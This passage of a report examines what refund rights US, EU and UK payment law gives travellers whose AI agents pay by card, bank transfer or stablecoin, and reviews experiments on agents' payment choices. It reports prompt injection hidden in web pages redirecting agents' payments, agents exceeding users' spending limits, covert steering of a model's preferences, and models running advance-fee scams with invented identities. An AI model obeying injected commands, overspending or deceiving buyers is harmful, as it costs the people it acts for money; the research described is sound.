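For credit cards, the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, no matter how late the cardholder reports it. If a thief orders something online with only the card number and the details printed on the card, the cardholder owes nothing. The issuer has the burden of proof here too.

The definition of unauthorized use is narrower for credit cards than for debit cards. It covers only use by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and state law decides whether the user had that authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that the user may act. A traveller who stores a card with a shopping agent and sends it to make bookings has probably given it that authority, even for a booking above the limit. Under an official comment,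 as under the one in Regulation E, a cardholder who lets a family member or co-worker use the card must pay for purchases that go beyond the cardholder's instructions until the issuer learns that the person may no longer use it.

A traveller whose agent overspends is therefore in much the same position with either card. The big difference is in disputes with merchants, where Regulation Z gives the traveller rights that Regulation E does not.

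The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* gives the traveller the more useful right. A charge for goods or services that the consumer did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, is a billing error. The traveller sends the issuer a written notice within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and need not contact the merchant first. The issuer must acknowledge the notice within 30 days and finish its investigation within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. Meanwhile, the traveller can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer can't report it as overdue. If the traveller is right, the issuer must credit the full amount.

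Whether something was delivered "as agreed" is judged against the order the agent placed. Late delivery, the wrong quantity and delivery to the wrong place all count as billing errors, but a room that the agent booked in the wrong city does not, because it matches the order. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's note, predicts that some consumers who simply dislike an agent's choice will claim that delivery failed, and that merchants will bear the loss. The rule doesn't cover the quality of something the consumer has accepted. It isn't clear whether an agent that downloads a file has accepted it for its user, since this depends on state law.

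The other right lets the cardholder raise against the issuer most claims they could raise against the merchant, including claims about quality, but it has more conditions. The cardholder must first try in good faith to settle with the merchant, the purchase must exceed $50, and it must have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home. State law also determines where an internet purchase takes place. The claim can't exceed what the cardholder still owes on the purchase, so someone who has already paid the card bill may have nothing left to withhold.

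### Is software "a person other than the consumer"?

The comparison with the nephew is imperfect because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, and a language model is neither. So it's not obvious who initiates a transfer when an agent pays.

One answer is that the traveller initiated the payment by using the agent as a tool, like a web browser. In that case no other person initiated the transfer, so it can't be unauthorized and the furnished-access exception is irrelevant. Another answer is that the company that runs the agent initiated the payment, since it is an organization and its servers gave the order. But the traveller furnished the card to that company, so the exception applies. If the agent has merely overspent, the traveller bears the loss under either answer.

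The answer matters more when an attacker takes over the agent, such as by hiding a command in a web page. The traveller can argue that the attacker initiated the transfer, had no authority and never received the card from the traveller. The bank can reply that the order came from the traveller's own agent, using credentials the traveller had supplied. The comments deal with a thief who obtains a card by fraud, but this attacker never obtained the card. The traveller's argument fits the purpose of the rule better, since the exception concerns people the consumer chose to trust, though the bank's records would be consistent with its own argument.

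Lawyers disagree about how settled the law is. Goodwin considers disputes between users and banks "largely settled" and says users are responsible for the consequences of giving their credentials to a third party, "human or AI", but it cites no court ruling on an AI agent. The Consumer Bankers Association considers the same question unresolved, including whether storing a card with an agent triggers the exception. In Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, financial services attorneys say agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, as major banks move to keep agents out of customers' accounts.

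The closest appellate ruling concerns a hacking law. According to the JOLT Digest, a federal district court in March 2026 barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to help Amazon customers shop, because Amazon had withdrawn permission. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated that order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's holding that a customer who gives the agent a task on Amazon is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court also held that an AI agent is not a person under the statute's plain language.

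Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers directed the agent, and the facts gave this argument some support. The agent sent screenshots to those servers and received instructions back, according to the passage of the opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The court still attributed the access to the user, which protects AI companies from website owners. If a court applied the same reasoning to Regulation E, it would treat the traveller as the one who initiated the payment, and that would weaken consumers' claims against their banks.

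One case about a different statute supports only limited conclusions. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls the issue one of first impression and stresses that the court decided it on the facts presented. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and sent the case back for further proceedings. A court could also distinguish a browser assistant that a user directs from an agent that runs overnight on a company's servers and pays from its own wallet.

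General agency law supports the Ninth Circuit's view. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, requires both sides to agree to the relationship, and one of its comments describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On this view, an "AI agent" isn't a legal agent and owes its user no legal duties of its own, though the company that supplies it may owe some. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), an AI wallet can't be held legally responsible under existing US law.

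An agent's purchases can bind its user even though software has no legal status. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed what they did. The traveller can't get out of a booking just by proving that only the agent saw the terms. The act lets individuals undo certain mistakes they made if a merchant's program gave them no chance to correct the error, but it's doubtful that an agent's mistake counts as its user's own.

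Regulators have spoken more clearly about businesses that use AI agents. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that these companies remain responsible when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). A Canadian tribunal took a similar position in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), when it made the airline pay for its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds. Ferguson's statement and the ruling both concern a company's responsibility for its own software, so they would help a traveller misled by a hotel's agent but don't settle who pays when the traveller's own agent makes a mistake.

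### What the GENIUS Act gives stablecoin holders

If the agent pays in stablecoins, the traveller must rely on different law. The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025 and takes effect no later than January 18, 2027, regulates companies that issue stablecoins for payments. Issuers must hold at least a dollar of cash, short-term Treasury securities or similarly safe assets for every dollar of tokens. They must publish a monthly breakdown of these reserves and set out clear procedures for redeeming tokens promptly. If an issuer fails, token holders come ahead of its other creditors. Issuers must also be able to freeze tokens when a lawful order requires it.

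These rules make it much more likely that $390 in stablecoins is worth $390 to whoever holds them, including a fraudster who receives the traveller's tokens. The act doesn't limit losses from unauthorized transfers, require anyone to investigate errors, or give the buyer a right to dispute a purchase. It also doesn't give the tokens the government insurance that bank deposits have.

Regulation E could fill part of this gap, but whether it applies depends on the wallet. It covers accounts that a financial institution holds for a consumer, including prepaid accounts, which can be loaded with funds and serve mainly to pay unaffiliated merchants or other people. A spending wallet at a crypto company looks like a prepaid account if stablecoins count as "funds", a term that neither EFTA nor the regulation defines. In *Rider v. Uphold HQ* (2023), a federal court in New York held that cryptocurrency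 can be funds under EFTA. In *Yuille v. Uphold HQ*, also in 2023, another judge in that court dismissed a claim because the customer had used the account to invest, which is not a personal or household purpose. The CFPB proposed in January 2025 to interpret EFTA as covering such wallets, but withdrew the proposal that May.

Even a wallet that qualifies may give the consumer little protection. A company that gives the required warnings need not apply the liability limits to most prepaid accounts whose owners it hasn't identified. An identity check therefore benefits the payer legally, and a wallet opened with just a name and an email address may not be covered by the limits.

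A self-custodied wallet almost certainly falls outside Regulation E, because no institution holds the money or has agreed to transfer it. The consumer has no bank to notify, and no bank has to investigate or bear the burden of proof.

Doubts about EFTA's reach extend beyond crypto to ordinary wire transfers. Manatt's *Federal Courts Split on Whether the Electronic Funds Transfer Act Applies* describes two conflicting federal decisions. A California court dismissed a claim over a $110,000 wire that a scammer had tricked a consumer into sending, holding that EFTA doesn't cover consumer wires, while a New York court held that it may cover some of them.

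Regulation Z's billing-error rules can cover a credit card purchase made through a payment intermediary, but only if the card is charged at the time of the purchase and for the same amount. A traveller who used a credit card to load a wallet with stablecoins last month therefore has no claim under these rules for a booking made today. A traveller whose agent uses the card to buy exactly $390 of stablecoins at checkout has a better argument, though the comment's example is an internet payment service, not a stablecoin exchange. The card issuer might also treat the charge as a cash advance.

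### Four ways a purchase can go wrong

The table shows what federal payment law gives a US traveller in four situations. Card networks' own chargeback rules may give more.

| What happens | Credit card | Debit card | Instant bank transfer | Stablecoin from a self-custodied wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent overspends | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| A fake seller deceives the agent | Refund of the purchase and of later theft | Refund of later theft only, within the liability limits | Usually nothing | Nothing |
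| A real seller doesn't deliver | Refund, if the notice is in time | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The agent obeys but picks a rail the user would have refused | Nothing for the choice | Nothing for the choice | Nothing for the choice | Nothing for the choice |

**The agent overspends.** The traveller sets a limit of $400 and the agent books a room for $600. The furnished-access exception and its counterpart for credit cards leave the traveller liable for the charge. The hotel has done nothing wrong, so there is no billing error. A claim against the company that supplies the agent looks more promising, because the agent broke an explicit limit. The bank is badly placed to help, because it may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference. Goodwin notes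 that Visa requires providers of agentic payments to verify the user's instruction and keep records of it. Those records could supply the missing evidence for card payments.

**A fake seller deceives the agent.** The agent pays $400 to a website that imitates a hotel. It meant to pay that site, so the payment is authorized whichever payment system it uses. With a credit card, the traveller can still report a billing error because nobody provided the room. Regulation E provides no such remedy for debit cards, so the traveller depends on the network's chargeback rules. If the fraudster keeps the card number and charges another $900 the next day, that payment is unauthorized on either card. With stablecoins, the fraudster can't reuse the agent's signature to take more, but the traveller loses the original payment.

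**A real seller doesn't deliver.** Suppose the agent books a real hotel room, but the hotel closes before the traveller arrives. The credit card again gives the best protection, though the deadline for a billing-error notice can pass too early. If the agent books in January for a stay in July, and the charge appears on a statement at the start of February, the 60 days for the notice end in early April, three months before anyone knows there is a problem. The cardholder could then raise the claim directly against the issuer, if the balance is still unpaid and the distance rule doesn't bar the claim, or rely on the card network's chargeback period. On the other payment systems, federal payment law leaves the traveller to pursue the hotel.

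Buy now, pay later loans are harder to place in the table. Many interest-free plans with four instalments fall outside Regulation Z's card rules, and in 2025 the CFPB withdrew an interpretation that had extended dispute rights to them. If the traveller repays by card, that card's rules cover the instalment payments but may not cover the purchase of the room.

**The agent follows its instructions but picks a payment method the user would have refused.** The $390 stablecoin booking described at the start is one example, but this can also happen without crypto. If a hotel adds a 3% surcharge for credit cards, the agent saves $12 by paying with a debit card, and the user loses the rights against the merchant that Regulation Z gives credit card users.

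This case is the hardest to remedy, because nobody has broken a rule or a promise. The agent had actual authority to pay and paid the right amount, so the transfer was neither unauthorized nor an error. If the room is fine, the traveller has lost a right they didn't need, and a court would have no loss to compensate. If the hotel is closed, the traveller has lost $390, but the hotel caused that loss, and the payment system only removed the refund.

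That leaves a claim against the agent's supplier, which would have to rest on some duty to consider refunds. The supplier's terms might include one, but participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium thought consumers had too little bargaining power to negotiate significant protection. They were equally sceptical of small lawsuits over defective agents, because of legal fees and arbitration clauses that block class actions. A deception claim would be stronger if the supplier had hidden a commission on stablecoin payments, but the agent in this example has no hidden incentive.

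Goodwin discusses a similar problem in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. A traveller could likewise argue that a refundable payment was implied, but this argument is weaker because some people would happily take the $10. To reduce the risk of lawsuits, Goodwin advises suppliers to ask the user before paying through a new payment system, though current US payment law doesn't clearly require this.

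### Legal costs that the user may not foresee

Paying in digital assets may also impose duties on the traveller. In the United States, these duties belong in the term *e*, which the earlier examples set to zero.

**Sanctions.** The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) forbids US persons to deal with the people, companies and crypto addresses on its lists. It can impose a civil penalty even on someone who didn't know the payee was blocked. The maximum under the main sanctions statute is more than $370,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. Banks and card networks routinely screen payments, and so does Coinbase's x402 facilitator. An agent that pays directly from its own wallet may not screen them. Under its enforcement guidelines, OFAC considers knowledge and harm, so a fine over one innocent hotel booking is very unlikely. The risk is more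 serious for a business whose agents pay thousands of unknown addresses.

**Tax records.** The Internal Revenue Service has treated digital assets as property since 2014. Spending a stablecoin is therefore a sale of property, which the user has to record and report even when the gain is zero or a fraction of a cent. The tax can be significant if the agent sells another asset to make the payment. Suppose the traveller bought ether for $200 two years ago, and the agent swaps it for $390 in stablecoins to book the room. At a 15% rate, the traveller owes $28.50 in tax on the $190 gain, nearly three times the $10 discount. The traveller would also have owed tax on a later sale, but the agent chose the date without being asked.

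**Claims against an unknown payee.** A traveller whom no bank will refund still has an ordinary contract or fraud claim, however they paid. To use it, they have to name a defendant and find assets, and a blockchain address provides neither. If the money went to an exchange, a court order might reveal who owns the account there, but a lawyer's first letter could cost more than the $390 the traveller lost. The claim may be quite good against a well-known travel site, even without a chargeback.

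### Refund rights in the European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law also separates unauthorized payments from authorized ones. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, and the payer is liable for at most €50. The payer has up to 13 months to report it. But a grossly negligent payer can lose this protection, whereas negligence makes no difference under Regulation E. PSD2 also requires customers to keep their security credentials safe, so a bank might treat giving them to an agent as gross negligence.

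One European right comes closer to covering an agent that overspends. A payer has eight weeks to request a refund of an authorized payment that the payee initiated if the authorization didn't state the exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. If a court took the traveller's original instruction as the authorization, this right might cover a $600 room booked on a vague request for something cheap. It doesn't apply if the authorization is the agent's approval of an exact total at checkout. The standard euro direct debit scheme is simpler because it lets consumers claim a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason.

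PSD2 doesn't entitle consumers to a refund when goods fail to arrive. The EU's crypto regulation gives holders of stablecoins tied to a single currency the right to redeem them from the issuer at face value. Like the GENIUS Act, this right protects the token's value but not the purchase.

The United Kingdom has a stronger rule for credit cards. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the card issuer liable alongside the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract, if the item's cash price is more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The buyer can claim the full loss from the issuer even after paying the card bill, and even if only the deposit went on the card. The section has no distance limit, but it requires a link between the buyer, the card issuer and the seller. An intermediary can break that link, as might happen if an agent's supplier buys the room with its own card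 and then bills the traveller.

Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule covers people who were deceived, and it's unclear how it applies when the fraudster deceived only the agent. It doesn't cover disputes with genuine sellers. If a British traveller's agent saves a few pounds by paying a genuine hotel by bank transfer instead of credit card, and the hotel then shuts, the traveller has no section 75 claim and can't use the reimbursement rule either.

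## Experiments on which money and which terms AI models choose

A traveller has little legal recourse once an agent has paid by an unprotected method, so the agent's choice of method matters a lot. In theory, an agent told only to minimize cost will give up refund rights for any saving, however small. Experiments can test whether language models do this. So far, researchers have asked models which money they prefer and have watched agents shop in simulated stores, but they have done little to connect the two.

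### What models say about money

The best-known study is *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, released in March 2026 by the Bitcoin Policy Institute. The institute is a US research group that works on bitcoin, a digital currency that no company issues and whose price floats freely. The study reports how 36 models from six developers answered when asked how they would save, set prices, pay and settle debts.

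According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Methodology*, every model received the same system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a question. The prompt described the model as "an autonomous AI agent operating independently in a digital economy", with its own resources and no loyalty to any currency. The model had to judge each kind of money by eight properties: reliability, speed, cost-efficiency, censorship resistance, programmability, counterparty risk (the danger that someone else fails to pay what they owe), volatility and long-term value. It also had to state a clear preference and leave out disclaimers about being an AI.

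Each model then answered 28 scenarios, seven for each use of money. None of the scenarios listed possible answers. In one savings scenario, the agent has earned 100,000 units of value and wants to preserve their purchasing power for five years. The payment scenarios included buying computing power and paying other agents. Each model answered every scenario with three random seeds at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is, for a total of 252 answers per model and 9,072 in all.

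Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each answer and put it in one of seven categories: bitcoin, stablecoins, other cryptocurrencies, bank money, tokenized assets such as gold, units of computing power or energy, and unclassified. If an answer split the money between several of these, the model put it in the category with the largest share.

| Use of money | Stablecoins | Bitcoin | Bank money | Other or unclassified |
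|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 53.2% | 36.0% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| Settlement | 43.4% | 30.9% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Setting prices | 29.5% | 47.0% | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| Savings | 6.7% | 79.1% | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| All answers | 33.2% | 48.3% | 8.9% | 9.6% |

In the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Models*, bitcoin's average share across all four uses varied widely by developer: 68.0% for Anthropic's models, 51.7% for DeepSeek's, 43.0% for Google's, 39.2% for xAI's, 34.9% for MiniMax's and 25.9% for OpenAI's. Anthropic's models made up a third of the sample, which raises bitcoin's overall share. If each developer counted equally, that share would be 43.8% instead of 48.3%.

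OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose stablecoins in 38.9% of its answers, bank money in 37.7% and bitcoin in 18.3%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose bitcoin in 76.6%, stablecoins in 16.3% and bank money in 5.2%. These figures cover all the scenarios, not just those about payments. Newer models have replaced both.

Answers also changed a lot from one version to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose bitcoin 88.5% of the time and never chose bank money. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, chose bitcoin 52.0% of the time and bank money 27.0%. In its summary, the institute concludes from Anthropic's older models that smarter models prefer bitcoin more. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the highest intelligence score in the study, preferred stablecoins. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would answer.

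The institute also reports that 91% of answers favoured "digitally-native money" over traditional money. That figure counts dollar stablecoins as digitally native, and it would fall to 56% if they counted as traditional money. For payments, though, separating stablecoins from bank dollars makes sense because different rules apply to transferring them.

### Why the answers say little about a shopper's agent

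The study cast each model as an independent economic actor, not as a buyer acting for a consumer. A program with no owner can't easily open a bank account or sue anyone, so money that requires neither is a sensible choice for it. One answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet included this reason: "As an agent without legal personhood, I face significant counterparty risk". This reasoning doesn't apply to the traveller in the hotel example, who is a legal person with a bank account and a card that has a dispute process.

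No money moved in the study, and no seller offered refund terms. The settlement scenarios touched on disputes and irreversible payments, but the eight properties in the system prompt didn't include refunds or fraud protection. In some answers that the Bitcoin Policy Institute quotes, models treat finality as an advantage. GPT-4.1, for example, praised stablecoin transfers as "final within seconds to minutes". Grok 4.1 Fast compared fees of one to five cents for USDC with PayPal's 2–4%, without mentioning in the quoted passage that PayPal's fee helps pay for a dispute process. The institute selected these individual quotations, so they don't show how common such reasoning was.

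The categories also don't separate payments by chargeback rights, the difference that matters most to a buyer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to count bank transfers and "traditional payment processors" together as bank money, so a credit card payment with those rights and a wire transfer without them would both fall into the 5.1%.

The payment result is less firm than the study's size makes it look. The 2,268 payment answers came from only seven questions, each of which the Bitcoin Policy Institute asked 324 times. Bitcoin's overall share stayed between 48.1% and 48.7% at all three temperatures, so random variation in the output made little difference. A different system prompt might have changed the result a lot, and the institute lists this among the study's limitations.

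The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which published the study, has an interest in the result. Its press release, *AI Models Overwhelmingly Prefer Bitcoin and Digital-Native Money Over Traditional Fiat* (2026), calls the institute nonpartisan but concludes that demand for bitcoin payment infrastructure will grow and that policymakers should prepare for it. The institute's president, David Zell, who co-authored the study, used to lead advocacy at the bitcoin company BTC Inc. Zell was more cautious than the press release, saying that models' preferences "reflect patterns in training data, not real forecasts", according to ForkLog's *AI Models Favour Bitcoin Over Stablecoins and Fiat*.

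Some of the criticism came from the crypto press. Blockworks' *Will AIs choose bitcoin?* argued that terms such as "censorship resistance" and "programmability" led the models towards crypto, because crypto's supporters have published so many explanations online of how it provides both. It also objected to the institute's claim to have found "revealed preferences". Economists use that phrase for preferences inferred from actual choices, and the models had only said what they would do.

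A later experiment suggests that the role in the prompt made a big difference. Wu (2026), in *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rank eight assets, including cash, bank deposits, gold and bitcoin, for different purposes. Bitcoin's average rank was 5.01 as "reliable money", 3.57 as a medium of exchange and 1.20 for an autonomous economic agent, where it was always in the top three. Wu didn't rerun the institute's prompts, and the list had no stablecoins or cards, so these results can't be used to correct the institute's payment percentages. But they make it unsafe to assume that a shopper's agent would share the preferences the institute found.

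Wu also swapped the listed properties of bitcoin and US Treasury bills. Bitcoin rose by up to two places when it was given the Treasury bill's properties, whereas hiding the assets' names never moved any asset by more than one place. An agent might therefore respond to refund rights if the checkout page listed them, although none of the properties in this test concerned refunds.

Wu also strengthened an internal feature associated with bitcoin in one open model, Gemma 3 27B. With the same prompt, the model went from leaning against bitcoin as a payment system to leaning towards it. Bitcoin's average share of the investment portfolios it proposed rose from 8.5% to 13.7%. A developer who earns fees from a payment company could in principle tilt an agent this way, and nobody could detect it by reading the agent's instructions.

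### Shopping agents, prices and positions

Shopping experiments are closer to the hotel booking because the agent has to choose something for a buyer. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store that shows eight products in two rows. They asked agents to pick a good product for a typical person and put it in the cart.

In one test, the listings were identical except that one was cheaper. When the difference was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper listing in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in more than 25%. Errors were far less common when the difference was 10%. GPT-4.1, a newer model, still failed about 9% of the time when the difference was small. The traveller's $10 discount is 2.5% of the price, so some of these older models might have kept the chargeback right only because they overlooked the discount. But the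 models had no instruction to look for the lowest price, and such an instruction would probably reduce these errors.

The main experiment used 500 random variations of the page for each of eight product categories. Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products, changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored". They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product *j* has a score *U<sub>j</sub>* and the agent's chance of choosing it is:

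**P(*j*) = exp(*U<sub>j</sub>*) ÷ [exp(*U*<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(*U*<sub>8</sub>)]**

The score adds up the effects of position, labels, price, rating and reviews. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row instead of the bottom row added 1.224 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds against an otherwise equal product by e<sup>1.224</sup>, or about 3.4. GPT-4.1 was more likely to choose products in the top row and in the first column, and its odds of choosing the top-left product were 8.7 times its odds of choosing an equal product at the bottom right.

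Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page. A seller that uses x402 sends the agent a list of payment options, so the order of that list could affect which one the agent picks. The experiment didn't test this, and it didn't vary returns, warranties or payment methods. The agents responded to ratings and reviews in the expected direction, which shows that they weigh at least some things besides price when the page displays them. The Amazon test in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* covered delivery speed, ratings and reviews as well as price.

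Microsoft researchers simulated a whole market instead of a single page. In Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, agents for customers search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find a business that met all the requirements at the lowest price. The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

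**utility = value × fit − price**

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the requested items. Under this formula, a refund right that the customer didn't ask for adds nothing to the score, so an agent that gave one up to save a dollar would score a dollar higher. This behaviour worries consumer advocates, but the experiment didn't reward it in practice because no business offered different refund terms. Payment messages had a field for the payment method, but the researchers didn't vary it, and the paper mentions refunds only as a feature that someone could add later.

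The agents also compared offers poorly, accepting the first one they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Even GPT-4.1, which compared the most, took the first contractor's offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. If the card price and the stablecoin price arrived in separate offers, an agent with this habit would often take whichever came first, regardless of the $10 difference.

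When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, total customer utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers better.

Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the agents with false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or prompt injection (commands hidden in text that the agent reads). Almost none of this worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulative business.

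*Whispers of Wealth* is also about prompt injection. In this red-team study, researchers attacked Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed "mandates" to record what a user has allowed an agent to buy, to find its weaknesses. Because the study tested agents under attack, it can't show whether an unmanipulated agent would value a refund. Zhang and colleagues warn that the ability to pay amplifies the consequences of prompt injection. If the payment is also final, the user can't reverse a purchase that an attacker caused.

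### Agents that see the refund terms

The closest experiment to the hotel example tested whether agents would buy things the user couldn't return. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave 16 models purchase decisions based on real reviews of clothing and hotels. They started with an entirely favourable purchase and changed one detail at a time, such as making the room non-refundable. Each model saw the return policy in a labelled field and could buy, ask the user or hold back. The researchers also varied the user's standing instruction in five steps, from buying only when certain to "just buy the best match".

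The models declined to buy a non-refundable hotel room automatically 81% of the time under the most cautious instruction and 10% of the time under the most permissive. For clothing on final sale, they declined 92% and 17% of the time. Much of the caution was unrelated to refunds, because even when everything was favourable, the models bought automatically only 34% of the time under the most cautious instruction, compared with 97% under the most permissive. So an agent with information that a purchase is irreversible may still go ahead if its instructions stress getting the job done.

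Fifteen people, each playing the shopper, judged the same kinds of purchases and were more cautious than many of the models. Even when every detail of a purchase was favourable, 37 of 63 judgments were against letting the agent buy without asking. The judges disagreed a good deal overall, but least about whether a purchase could be reversed, which suggests that a common rule would be easier to write for refund terms than for some other details.

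The models did better when they had a person's rules in writing. Shimizu and colleagues used each judge's answers to work out that judge's rules, such as asking before buying anything non-returnable, and added them to the agent's instructions. GPT-5.5 made 17% of the purchases that the judge would not have allowed, down from 51%. The weakest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, improved from 87% to 48%. These results may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers tested the rules on the same purchases they had used to write them.

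The experiment also included a large, unexplained discount from a new seller with no ratings. The more careful models refused it under every instruction, while the less careful ones started to accept it as the instructions became more permissive. Some models, then, already treat an odd bargain as a warning, which is relevant to the earlier worry that unreliable sellers could offer the biggest discounts for giving up protection.

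The payment method never changed in this study, and the non-refundable room cost the same as the refundable one. The results therefore can't show how large a discount would lead an agent to give up a refund. Real hotels usually charge less for non-refundable rooms, so agents would have more reason to choose them than they did here.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a protection resembling a warranty in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, which simulated a market where GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a good product and $6 by passing off a poor one as good, in which case the buyer lost $4. In one version, buyers could rely only on sellers' ratings. In the other, sellers could also back a claim with a deposit, which was $8 for a product advertised as good. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge a false claim and collect the deposit,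 which turned the buyer's $4 loss into a $3 gain and the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss.

On average over five runs, these guarantees cut misrepresented sales from 45.8 to 14.0 and raised total sales from 357.0 to 461.6. The buyers' total gain rose from $776.0 to $1,485.4, and sellers' profits rose as well. But when Lei and colleagues told the sellers that they were in a price war, the guarantees hardly reduced deception.

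The platform set the prices, so a product with a guarantee cost the same as one without, and buyers never had to choose between protection and a discount. The average gain per purchase rose from $2.17 to $3.22. Very roughly, then, a discount of $1 per item would have made up for the missing guarantees.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) studied whether models would run an advance-fee scam, in which a seller takes payment for goods that never come. The simulated buyers had four different personalities and could insist on paying on delivery. Excluding conversations in which the seller model refused to take part or warned the buyer, the trusting buyer paid in advance 89% of the time. A buyer who said plainly that paying in advance was a worry was no less likely to do it, and paid 92% of the time, usually after the seller offered to take half the money first. Only the "guarded" buyer stayed firm,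 paying in 21% of conversations.

Some sellers persuaded the guarded buyer to pay by inventing an identity. The model Kimi gave a made-up phone number in 16 of these conversations and got paid every time. Asking for a name and number doesn't replace a bank's identity check. The experiment varied when the buyer paid, but it didn't offer a lower price for paying early or a choice of payment systems.

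### The missing experiment

A search found no experiment in which an agent acting for a user chooses between a protected payment and a cheaper, unprotected one, although one may exist. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. The agent would get a test card, a test stablecoin wallet and a request such as "book this room at the lowest total price". It would then have to complete the purchase at a simulated store that accepts both payment methods, not just say how it would pay.

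The experiment should vary four things. The discount for the unprotected payment could be 0%, 1%, 3% or 8%, and the price could be $5, $400 or $4,000. The seller's record could show that 0.5%, 3% or 10% of recent orders had failed. The refund terms could appear only on a linked page, on the checkout page as well, or in the user's own request.

The earlier formula gives the discount above which a sensible agent would choose stablecoins over a card. Suppose again that a buyer recovers 80% of a loss by card and 10% in stablecoins. Giving up the card then costs the buyer 70% of the price whenever an order fails, so the break-even discount is 0.7 times the failure rate.

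| Orders that fail | Break-even discount | No discount | 1% discount | 3% discount | 8% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.35% | Card | Stablecoin | Stablecoin | Stablecoin |
| 3% | 2.1% | Card | Card | Stablecoin | Stablecoin |
| 10% | 7% | Card | Card | Card | Stablecoin |

A cost-minimizing agent would pay in stablecoins whenever there was a discount, and would be wrong in three of the nine discounted cases. An agent that always paid by card would be wrong in the other six. For example, with a failure rate of 0.5% and an 8% discount on a $400 room, the agent would spend $32 to keep protection worth $1.40. The experiment has to detect this mistake too, or it would reward agents for refusing every discount.

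The runs with no discount would also serve as the equal-price test described earlier for detecting a developer's bias. Because position and timing strongly affected agents in the shopping experiments, the researchers should shuffle the options and show both before the agent can pay. In some runs, they should replace the stablecoin payment with an instant bank transfer, because an agent that only avoids crypto would otherwise look like one that favors refundable payments.

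The price of the purchase doesn't change the break-even percentage for a user who can afford the loss. The researchers could add a line about the user's savings to some requests to test whether the agent is more careful when the user can't afford it.

These settings give 108 combinations, so testing one model on 30 different purchases per combination would take 3,240 runs. Each failure rate would appear in 1,080 of them, enough to estimate how often the agent chose the card to within about three percentage points if the runs were independent. Using 30 different purchases would be much better than repeating one purchase 30 times, because repetition can't show whether the result depends on the wording of a single question.

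The researchers should also record whether the agent opened the refund terms, asked the user before paying, or mentioned afterwards what it had given up. People should make the same choices for comparison, because the formula can't measure how much a particular user dislikes risk.

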